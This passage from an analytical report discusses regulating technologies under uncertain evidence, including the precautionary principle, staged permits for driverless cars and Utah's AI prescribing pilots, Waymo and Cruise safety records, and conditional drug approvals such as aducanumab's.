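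Zipper adds that comfortable driverless cars could encourage people to travel more. If the cars are 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in driving cancels the gain. Kalra and Groves included changes in the amount of driving in their model, but an increase matters more for cars that are 10% safer than for cars that are 70% safer.

The study makes a good case against demanding near-perfection. Even Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, sees no reason to hold back cars that have met every reasonable safety threshold. The argument for expansion is stronger now than in 2017, because Waymo's crash record is much more than 10% better than human drivers' record. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. That comparison supports expansion to similar streets but not to very different ones,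 just as an early result from one group of patients would not justify treating a very different group. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Slotkin also said that nobody fully knows how much a small share of driverless cars improves public health.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases in which assessors cannot estimate probabilities well enough to use the other rules. Its weak form, which comes from the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, is that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

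The main objection to the weak form is that, although it rules out one excuse for inaction, it does not specify how much evidence should trigger action or how strict the action should be. HSE fills some of this gap by applying the principle when two conditions hold. There must be good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, such as a similarity to a known hazard, and the uncertainty must be too great for an ordinary risk assessment. HSE then assumes a credible bad scenario and regulates as if it were true. For instance, it might treat a chemical suspected of causing cancer as one that does.

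The strong form puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not introduce a technology that could cause serious harm until they have shown that it will not. This gives a definite answer, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it can paralyse decision-making. Refusing a technology also has risks. Banning driverless cars, for example, leaves people exposed to human drivers. A regulator who applied the principle consistently would therefore have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. The strong form could also forbid the 5% pilot, since that might kill 25 people, and the regulator would then never get the missing evidence.

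In *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, imagines a modern regulator deciding whether to allow the first steam engine. A regulator who knew about climate change might well ban it, but the ban would also prevent the enormous improvement in living standards that followed. The OECD prefers to ask how to introduce a technology rather than whether to allow it, and suggests small pilots and periodic reviews.

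Some historical cases support stronger precaution. The OECD cites the European Environment Agency's finding that, in most of its historical case studies, harm had become more widespread by the time there was strong evidence of its cause. The agency adds that developers may have changed the product by then, which lets them claim the new version is safe. It concludes that regulators should act on weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a cause. This argument is most persuasive for damage that spreads and cannot be undone, because a pilot test may be impossible to contain.

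### The people exposed during a trial

The calculation counts the 25 people who might die in the pilot only as a number. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, contrasts Slotkin's argument with the opposite view of a co-author of a book on driverless cars, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. This argument is statistically weak, because patients die in many cancer trials and doctors compare their death rate with that of a control group. But patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, unlike a pedestrian hit by a test car.

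Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society, but that individual informed consent cannot be the test for allowing it. Developers often cannot identify everyone who might be affected. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person block a technology that benefits millions. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about yet.

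Van de Poel instead derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics:

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not weaken society's resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
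| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those people influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, or give them extra protection or benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or compensate for it |

A passenger can withdraw from a driverless taxi trial by taking the bus, but a pedestrian who lives in the area cannot. Approval by an elected body replaces individual consent, although a majority might vote to put the risk on a minority. The conditions on influence, vulnerable people and fair shares are meant to prevent this.

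Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override. A trial on public streets could therefore be acceptable even though pedestrians cannot withdraw. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes it easy for a developer to argue that an inconvenient condition does not apply. A regulator can limit this by deciding before the trial which conditions are essential.

Sharing risk fairly can conflict with saving the most lives. Koopman imagines driverless taxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, about 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on US roads were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all other road deaths stopped, the total would fall to about 22,600. The taxis would easily pass a test of overall deaths, but pedestrians who never used them would be three times as likely to be killed. Koopman therefore wants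 several thresholds, including one that forbids any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group, so that a good result for passengers cannot make up for a bad one for pedestrians.

Setting separate thresholds for different groups of road users requires more evidence. Pedestrians account for roughly a fifth of road deaths, so the 275 million miles RAND calculated for all road deaths becomes about 1.5 billion for pedestrian deaths alone, even if no pedestrian dies. Before wide release, a regulator would have to judge pedestrian safety mainly from injuries, near misses and tests of how the car behaves around pedestrians.

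## Staged permits for driverless cars and AI prescribing

A regulator that has too little evidence to allow wide release can issue a staged permit, which lets a company start small and expand as good results come in. California regulates driverless cars this way, and in 2026 Utah began doing the same with AI systems that prescribe medicines.

### What a staged permit specifies

A complete staged permit has five parts:

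- The size of each step, in vehicles, miles, patients or places. A step should be small enough that a serious flaw would harm few people, and large enough for the flaw to show up.
- The supervision at each step, such as a driver who can take the wheel or a doctor who approves each prescription.
- The measurements, which should include mistakes that a supervisor corrected before they did any harm.
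- The test for moving up, which the regulator should fix before seeing the results.
- The trigger for moving back to an earlier step, or for stopping.

Expanding permits in small steps makes better use of the evidence. As the calculations for confidence bootstrapping showed, a clean record provides a fair amount of evidence about safety over a similar period of further use, but very little about a hundred times as much.

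The trigger for moving a company back a permit stage is hard to set because even an acceptable system has bad months by chance. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month, and the regulator accepts an average of one injury crash per million miles. If three injury crashes in a month trigger a step back, a fleet that just meets the standard has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the trigger to five crashes cuts that chance to 4%. But a fleet four times as dangerous would then have a 25% chance of getting through its first three months without reaching the trigger, up from about 1%. A regulator could use both thresholds, investigating after three crashes in a month and moving the company back after five.

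### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes three stages for cars:

| Stage | Supervision | Testing needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Safety driver in the car | 50,000 miles |
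| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 miles |
| Public deployment | Remote staff | None |

The manufacturer also has to prepare a safety case for its hardware, software and operations. Heavy trucks, which California previously barred, need 500,000 miles at each testing stage.

A company that runs a self-driving taxi service in California needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as one from the DMV. The programmes the commission set up in 2018 and 2020 separated unpaid pilot rides from paid service, and rides with a safety driver from rides without one. The law firm Covington notes in *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

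Fifty thousand miles is a short test. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. By the failure-free formula, a test with no injury crashes rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. The mileage requirement can catch cars with frequent, obvious faults, but evidence for any stronger claim has to come from the safety case.

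Companies must also report their mileage, collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Most of these events are more common than injuries, so regulators can learn from them sooner. If problems appear, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather without suspending the whole permit. Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and local emergency officials can order cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

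Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that people who drive a car remotely need a dedicated permit, while those who only assist it remotely need an ordinary driving licence. The DMV had originally proposed a permit for remote assistants too.

### Great Britain's approach

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on a general standard than on a fixed sequence of tests. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

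The government will explain the standard in a statement of safety principles. It consulted on ten draft principles from June to September 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) confirms that the final principles will help determine which vehicles may use public roads. Officials will also use them to evaluate each fleet's performance every year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). The minister expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027. A separate permit scheme, listed by the road-safety council PACTS, is meant to be the legal route for commercial passenger services with no driver.

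Britain's standard will be hard to check against crash statistics. Police record how often people crash, but nobody knows how many miles careful, sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Assessors can simulate how such a driver would respond in particular situations, but the result depends on their model of a careful driver.

California's approach has produced far more evidence than Britain's. By June 2026 Waymo had driven about 150 million miles in California without a human driver, while Britain was still consulting on its principles. British regulators can learn from that record, but they will need other evidence about roundabouts, narrow streets and driving on the left.

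### Cruise's suspension

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, gained its permits in stages under an earlier version of California's rules. In June 2022 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, at first with 30 cars, late at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to run paid services across the city at all hours, although city officials had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

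On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so in effect the DMV returned it to the first stage. The DMV's reasons included the danger to the public and Cruise's alleged misrepresentation of safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

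Testing with safety drivers was unlikely to reveal this fault, because a driver would take over after the car hit someone and engineers would rarely see what the software did next. The dispute over the video also shows how much a regulator depends on the company's account when deciding whether to withdraw a permit.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver by the end of October 2023, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues report in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By March 2026 it was driving more than four million miles a week, according to EVwire, enough to cover 7.14 million miles in less than two weeks.

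The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

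The first row comes from about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least about 85%. Waymo also had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, so there is no sign that it protects passengers at pedestrians' expense, at least for injuries. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected.

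### How the comparison works

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, with several adjustments:

- It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and leaves out freeways.
- It counts the vehicles in each crash. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.
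- It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this change, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.

Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the calculations. Its researchers published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

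Andrew J. Hawkins (2026) reported for The Verge that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, so if two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped robotaxi, the crash does not count against Waymo. Police data do not count such crashes against human drivers either, but robotaxis may cause them more often.

The figures also do not cover freeways or snowy cities, and they do not adjust for the time of day. They combine every software version since the service began, so a recent decline in safety would be hard to see. Waymo drove about 50 million of its miles between April and June 2026. If its injury rate had doubled in those months, the overall rate would have risen by less than a fifth.

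Koopman objected to the comparison with ordinary drivers because it includes old cars and drunk drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this objection. It found that in 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021.

These weaknesses are too small to account for an 82% reduction. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on city streets like those where they operate now.

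### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

At the human death rate in RAND's study, a fleet would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles. If those remained the only two, Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total for 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. At four million miles a week, it would get there around the end of 2027, or later if there were another death.

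The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but does not prove it. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test cannot reveal new types of accident that only a driverless car would cause, such as the dragging in San Francisco.

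### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with another state agency to waive particular rules for a limited time while a company tries out a product under supervision, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the state made such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

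The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases for AI prescription renewals. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, doctors check a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says that doctors must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone in that class, and later check about 10%.

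Doctronic has to report to the state every month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to count approvals and refusals separately and to state how often doctors agreed with each. Separating the two is good because a system that approved nearly everything could still have a high overall agreement rate if most requests were sound. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns about. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

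To move to the next phase, Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in the first, but the state's letter does not specify how many errors, or how serious, would keep it from advancing.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about renewals that no doctor checks first.

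About three months into the pilot, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, found that the pilot was still in its first phase, with no reports of serious safety incidents. When the system and the doctors disagreed, the cases carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found some possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them later.

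### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions. Adults with acne send facial images and answer questions, and the system chooses from a list of creams and other topical treatments that doctors have already approved. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions loosens supervision in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The second-stage reviews take place daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

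If the reviewers find no serious errors, the failure-free formula gives the highest error rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. The last column shows the effect of reviewers noticing only half of the serious errors.

| Patients reviewed, no serious error found | Highest error rate | If reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

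The first 100 patients could reveal a common problem, such as a treatment that the system often recommends to the wrong people, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 received a seriously wrong prescription, there would be a 61% chance of no such case among the first 500. At that rate, a service that treated 50,000 people would make about 50 of these errors.

An error rate of up to 0.6% may be tolerable for mild acne creams but would be alarming for insulin, so the safety of this pilot depends heavily on its narrow list of treatments. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. How much the disagreements matter depends on whether the doctor preferred a slightly different cream or saw that the patient didn't have acne.

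Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it might need FDA review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also leaves Nolla legally responsible and bars it from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

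### Easy first steps

Companies usually start where they expect the fewest problems. This protects the public, but good results there may not carry over. Waymo's figures for different cities show how hard it can be to predict the next step:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
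| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Human drivers crash more than three times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's crash rate is only about 20% higher there. Human drivers crash much less often in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, yet Waymo's rate is no lower. The difference between Waymo's rates in Los Angeles and San Francisco could be due to chance. Still, a regulator who ranked cities by how often human drivers crash would not have predicted this pattern.

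One remedy is to repeat the early stages whenever the context changes. Doctronic's rule does this by having doctors check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug. If doctors instead checked the first 250 renewals overall, nearly all of them might be for common blood pressure tablets, and the system could then start renewing diabetes medicines with almost no relevant evidence.

### Pressure to move up

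Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which leaves little to pay a doctor to review every case. Utah's agreements also last only 12 months, so a company that spends nine months in the first stage has little time left to show that its system can work alone.

Early stages can be too short if they are measured only by the number of patients. If Nolla signs up 100 people in its first week, doctors could approve all their prescriptions before anyone knows whether the treatments worked, since acne creams often take six weeks or more to work. A regulator could avoid this by requiring both a set number of patients and a minimum follow-up period.

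Cruise was also under commercial pressure, because it had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and could reach that only by expanding quickly. But fast expansion is not always reckless, since Waymo also grew about 25-fold in two years.

### Supervisors who hide faults

A good supervisor can make an unsafe system look safe. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 2% of prescriptions and a doctor catches 95% of those errors. In the first stage, when the doctor checks each prescription before it is issued, one in 1,000 reaches a patient with a serious error. If the doctor stops checking in advance, the figure rises to one in 50, although the software has not changed.

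Regulators therefore need to know what the system would have done without help. For prescriptions, that means recording its original answer and the doctor's reason for changing it. For cars, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo's cars can also request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the company's crash record is evidence about the cars and the staff together. That record would be less reassuring if the fleet grew much faster than the staff.

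Supervisors can also fail to notice errors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Doctors who have approved hundreds of good prescriptions may stop reading them closely. The company would then report high agreement between doctors and the AI, which could mean either that the AI is good or that the doctors have stopped checking. To tell the difference, a regulator could have doctors decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, or add a few deliberate errors and count how many the doctors catch.

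Utah is considering a legal definition of proper supervision. Its draft law of 24 November 2026 would require a clinician to evaluate each result before it reaches the patient and to have the authority to reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

- checking only a sample
- looking at results that patients have already received
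- confirming only that the software ran or that someone filled in the whole form
- letting results go ahead unless a clinician stops them
- using a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information

By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would still allow the later stages, but only under a temporary agreement with the state. There would therefore be no permanent permit for a prescribing system that passed every stage.

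## Conditional approval in medicine

Utah's prescribing pilots are less than a year old, but drug regulators have approved medicines on incomplete evidence since 1992. A conditional approval lets a company sell a medicine early but requires it to supply the missing evidence later. The FDA created its version, accelerated approval, during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before trials could finish. The European Union has had a similar scheme, the conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006.

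### Surrogate endpoints

Most of these early decisions depend on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers can make sooner than the outcome patients care about.

| Disease | Surrogate endpoint | Outcome that matters |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | Amount of virus in the blood | AIDS and death |
| Cancer | Tumour shrinkage, or time until the tumour grows | Length and quality of life |
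| Alzheimer's disease | Amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain | Memory and daily functioning |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Amount of the protein dystrophin in muscle | Ability to walk and breathe |

A tumour may shrink within weeks, while a trial that measures survival can take years. But a drug can improve a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, without helping the patient. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease rather than its cause, the improvement may be too small to matter, or the drug may do harm in some other way.

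The best-known warning came from heart drugs. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats they suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

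Doctors had relied on a link between irregular beats and death in individual patients. Such a link is weak support for a surrogate, because sicker patients may simply have more irregular beats. Much better evidence would be a pattern across many earlier trials in which the drugs that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most. For a new kind of drug, those earlier trials often do not exist.

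### Who qualifies and what must follow

The US and European schemes differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional marketing authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Drugs for serious conditions that offer a meaningful advantage over available treatments | Medicines that meet an unmet need in a life-threatening, seriously debilitating or rare disease, or in a public health emergency |
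| Evidence at approval | An effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, or on an early clinical outcome | Benefits that outweigh the risks on the data so far, and a good prospect of full data later |
| Duty afterwards | Usually a confirmatory trial, to show that patients benefit | Specific studies with deadlines |
| Duration | No expiry date | One year, renewable |
| If the evidence is good | Traditional approval | Standard authorisation |
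| If it is not | The FDA can withdraw approval | The European Commission can revoke the authorisation or decline to renew it |

European law also requires that the benefit of having the medicine now outweigh the risk of approving it with incomplete data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence, and the European Commission decides. The law doesn't prescribe a particular kind of surrogate endpoint, so the EMA judges each one as part of the overall balance of benefits and risks.

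A US approval remains in force until the FDA removes it, so a company whose trial has failed has little reason to withdraw its medicine quickly. A European conditional authorisation lapses unless the Commission renews it, which should make weak medicines easier to remove, although regulators can keep renewing for years. The Commission conditionally authorised Translarna, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. Two later placebo-controlled trials missed their main goals. The EMA's medicines committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the Commission followed that advice in March 2025, nearly 11 years after authorisation.

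### The 2022 US reform

The FDA was also slow to withdraw Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The agency approved it in 2011 after a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial used early birth as a surrogate for harm to the baby. In 2019 the confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, found almost no difference, with 11.0% on the drug and 11.5% on placebo giving birth before 35 weeks. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the agency held a hearing two years later. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial's result.

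Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law in December 2022. It made four main changes:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards.
- By the date of approval, the agency must specify the conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
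- The company must report on its progress about every six months. Failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now a legal violation.
- The FDA has a shorter withdrawal procedure. The company gets an explanation, a chance to meet the commissioner or a representative, and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

Starting the trial early matters because recruitment gets harder once the drug is on sale. Few patients will accept a one-in-two chance of placebo if their doctor can prescribe the drug. Fashoyin-Aje and colleagues at the FDA (2022) reported in *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* that failed cancer uses stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Part of the difference may be because companies started trials sooner for their more promising drugs.

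The agency completed its first withdrawal under the new procedure in February 2024, about seven months after giving formal notice. The drug was Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. In its confirmatory trial, median survival was about 20 months for patients on Pepaxto and 25 months for those on the comparison treatment. The European Commission had approved the drug in 2022 after seeing the same trial, but only for a narrower group of patients in whom the EMA thought the results were better. Regulators can reach different decisions from the same confirmatory trial, especially when they disagree about whether to trust results from a subgroup of its patients.

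### How many approvals were confirmed

The best recent evidence on outcomes comes from cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed every cancer use that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2023. There were 129 of them, counting each combination of a drug and a disease separately. For the 46 approved by the end of 2017, which had at least five years of follow-up, the results were:

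| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others, so the FDA made at least nine of the 29 conversions without proof that patients lived longer or better. Across the whole period, the FDA converted 48 uses. It based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), and most of the rest on tumour response. Companies therefore often confirmed a result on one surrogate measure with a result on another.

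These drugs may work even though this hasn't been proven. In many cancer trials, patients on the comparison treatment switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which can hide a survival benefit. Some cancers also progress so slowly that a survival trial would take a decade. But patients and doctors don't know how much these drugs help, and regular approval removes most of the pressure to find out.

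Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 such drugs each treat 1,000 patients a year for the 3.6 years before a decision. At the rates Liu and colleagues found, the 43 beneficial drugs would provide about 155,000 patient-years of treatment that patients would otherwise have missed. The 22 drugs that the FDA later withdrew would account for 79,000 patient-years, and the 35 with no proven benefit for 126,000. Whether early approval is worthwhile depends on how much the beneficial drugs help and how toxic the others are. Halving the time to a decision would halve all three figures, but patients on the beneficial drugs would lose out only if they would have had to wait for approval.

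If the effective drugs are already on sale, finishing the confirmatory trials sooner spares patients from taking ineffective ones, without harming those who take the effective ones. But companies have often finished late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

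The EMA's 2017 review of its first ten years of conditional authorisation covers 30 authorisations. Regulators had converted 11 to standard authorisations, after an average of four years, and had not revoked or suspended any. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional. This group is older and smaller than the US one. Conversion meant that companies had met their obligations, which did not always include showing that patients lived longer.

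Even an early result on survival can be wrong if the trial is small. In 2016 the European Commission conditionally authorised the cancer drug olaratumab after a trial of 133 people with soft tissue sarcoma. Median survival was 26.5 months with the drug and 14.7 months without it. In the confirmatory trial of 509 patients, it was 20.4 months with the drug and 19.7 months without it. The Commission revoked the authorisation in July 2019, within a few months of that result.

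### The aducanumab dispute

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, was an antibody that removed amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two almost identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 people in each. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed.

Seven months later Biogen reversed its position. With additional data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less over 18 months than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE the high-dose group did slightly worse than placebo. Biogen's explanation was that more people in EMERGE had received the full dose for long enough, after a change in the rules partway through. This was possible, but Biogen came up with it after seeing the results. Researchers usually test such an explanation by running another trial.

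In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

The agency then changed the basis for its decision, and in June 2021 it granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. It had not asked its advisers about approval on that basis, and three of them resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to submit the final report of a confirmatory trial.

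There were good reasons both for and against approving aducanumab. No existing treatment slowed Alzheimer's, and aducanumab clearly removed amyloid. But it had also removed amyloid in the ENGAGE trial without helping patients, and several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. About 35% of people on the high dose had swelling in the brain, compared with 3% on placebo. Most of those with swelling had no symptoms, but a few became seriously ill.

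Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. In December 2021 the EMA's medicines committee recommended against approving the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for amyloid drugs with accelerated approval only when patients took them in a randomised trial. This limited use of the drug far more than its label did. Congressional investigators later called the FDA's approval process "rife with irregularities", partly because of unusually close contact between the agency and Biogen.

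Biogen gave up aducanumab in January 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial, saying the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The trial therefore cannot settle whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was the better guide to the drug's effect. A company can leave required evidence incomplete if it no longer wants to keep the product.

The FDA gave a similar drug, lecanemab, accelerated approval in January 2023, again because it removed amyloid, but this time the confirmatory trial had already finished. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported that, among 1,795 participants, those on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on placebo. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval six months after granting it. Lecanemab's success makes amyloid more credible as a surrogate, at least for drugs that remove a lot of it. However, the difference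 between the groups was 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, and doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice it. A drug's effect on amyloid is a much weaker guide to the size of its benefit than to whether it has one.

### Adaptive licensing

Both schemes let a company start selling to everyone within the approved use on the first day. Eichler and colleagues, who objected in 2012 to treating a newly licensed medicine as fully vetted, proposed widening access as evidence grows. Under adaptive licensing, a medicine would go through repeated rounds:

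1. The regulator licenses it early for a small group, usually the patients with the most to gain.
2. Researchers collect data on as many of those patients as possible, through further trials and patient registries.
3. The regulator reviews the results and widens, narrows or withdraws the licence.

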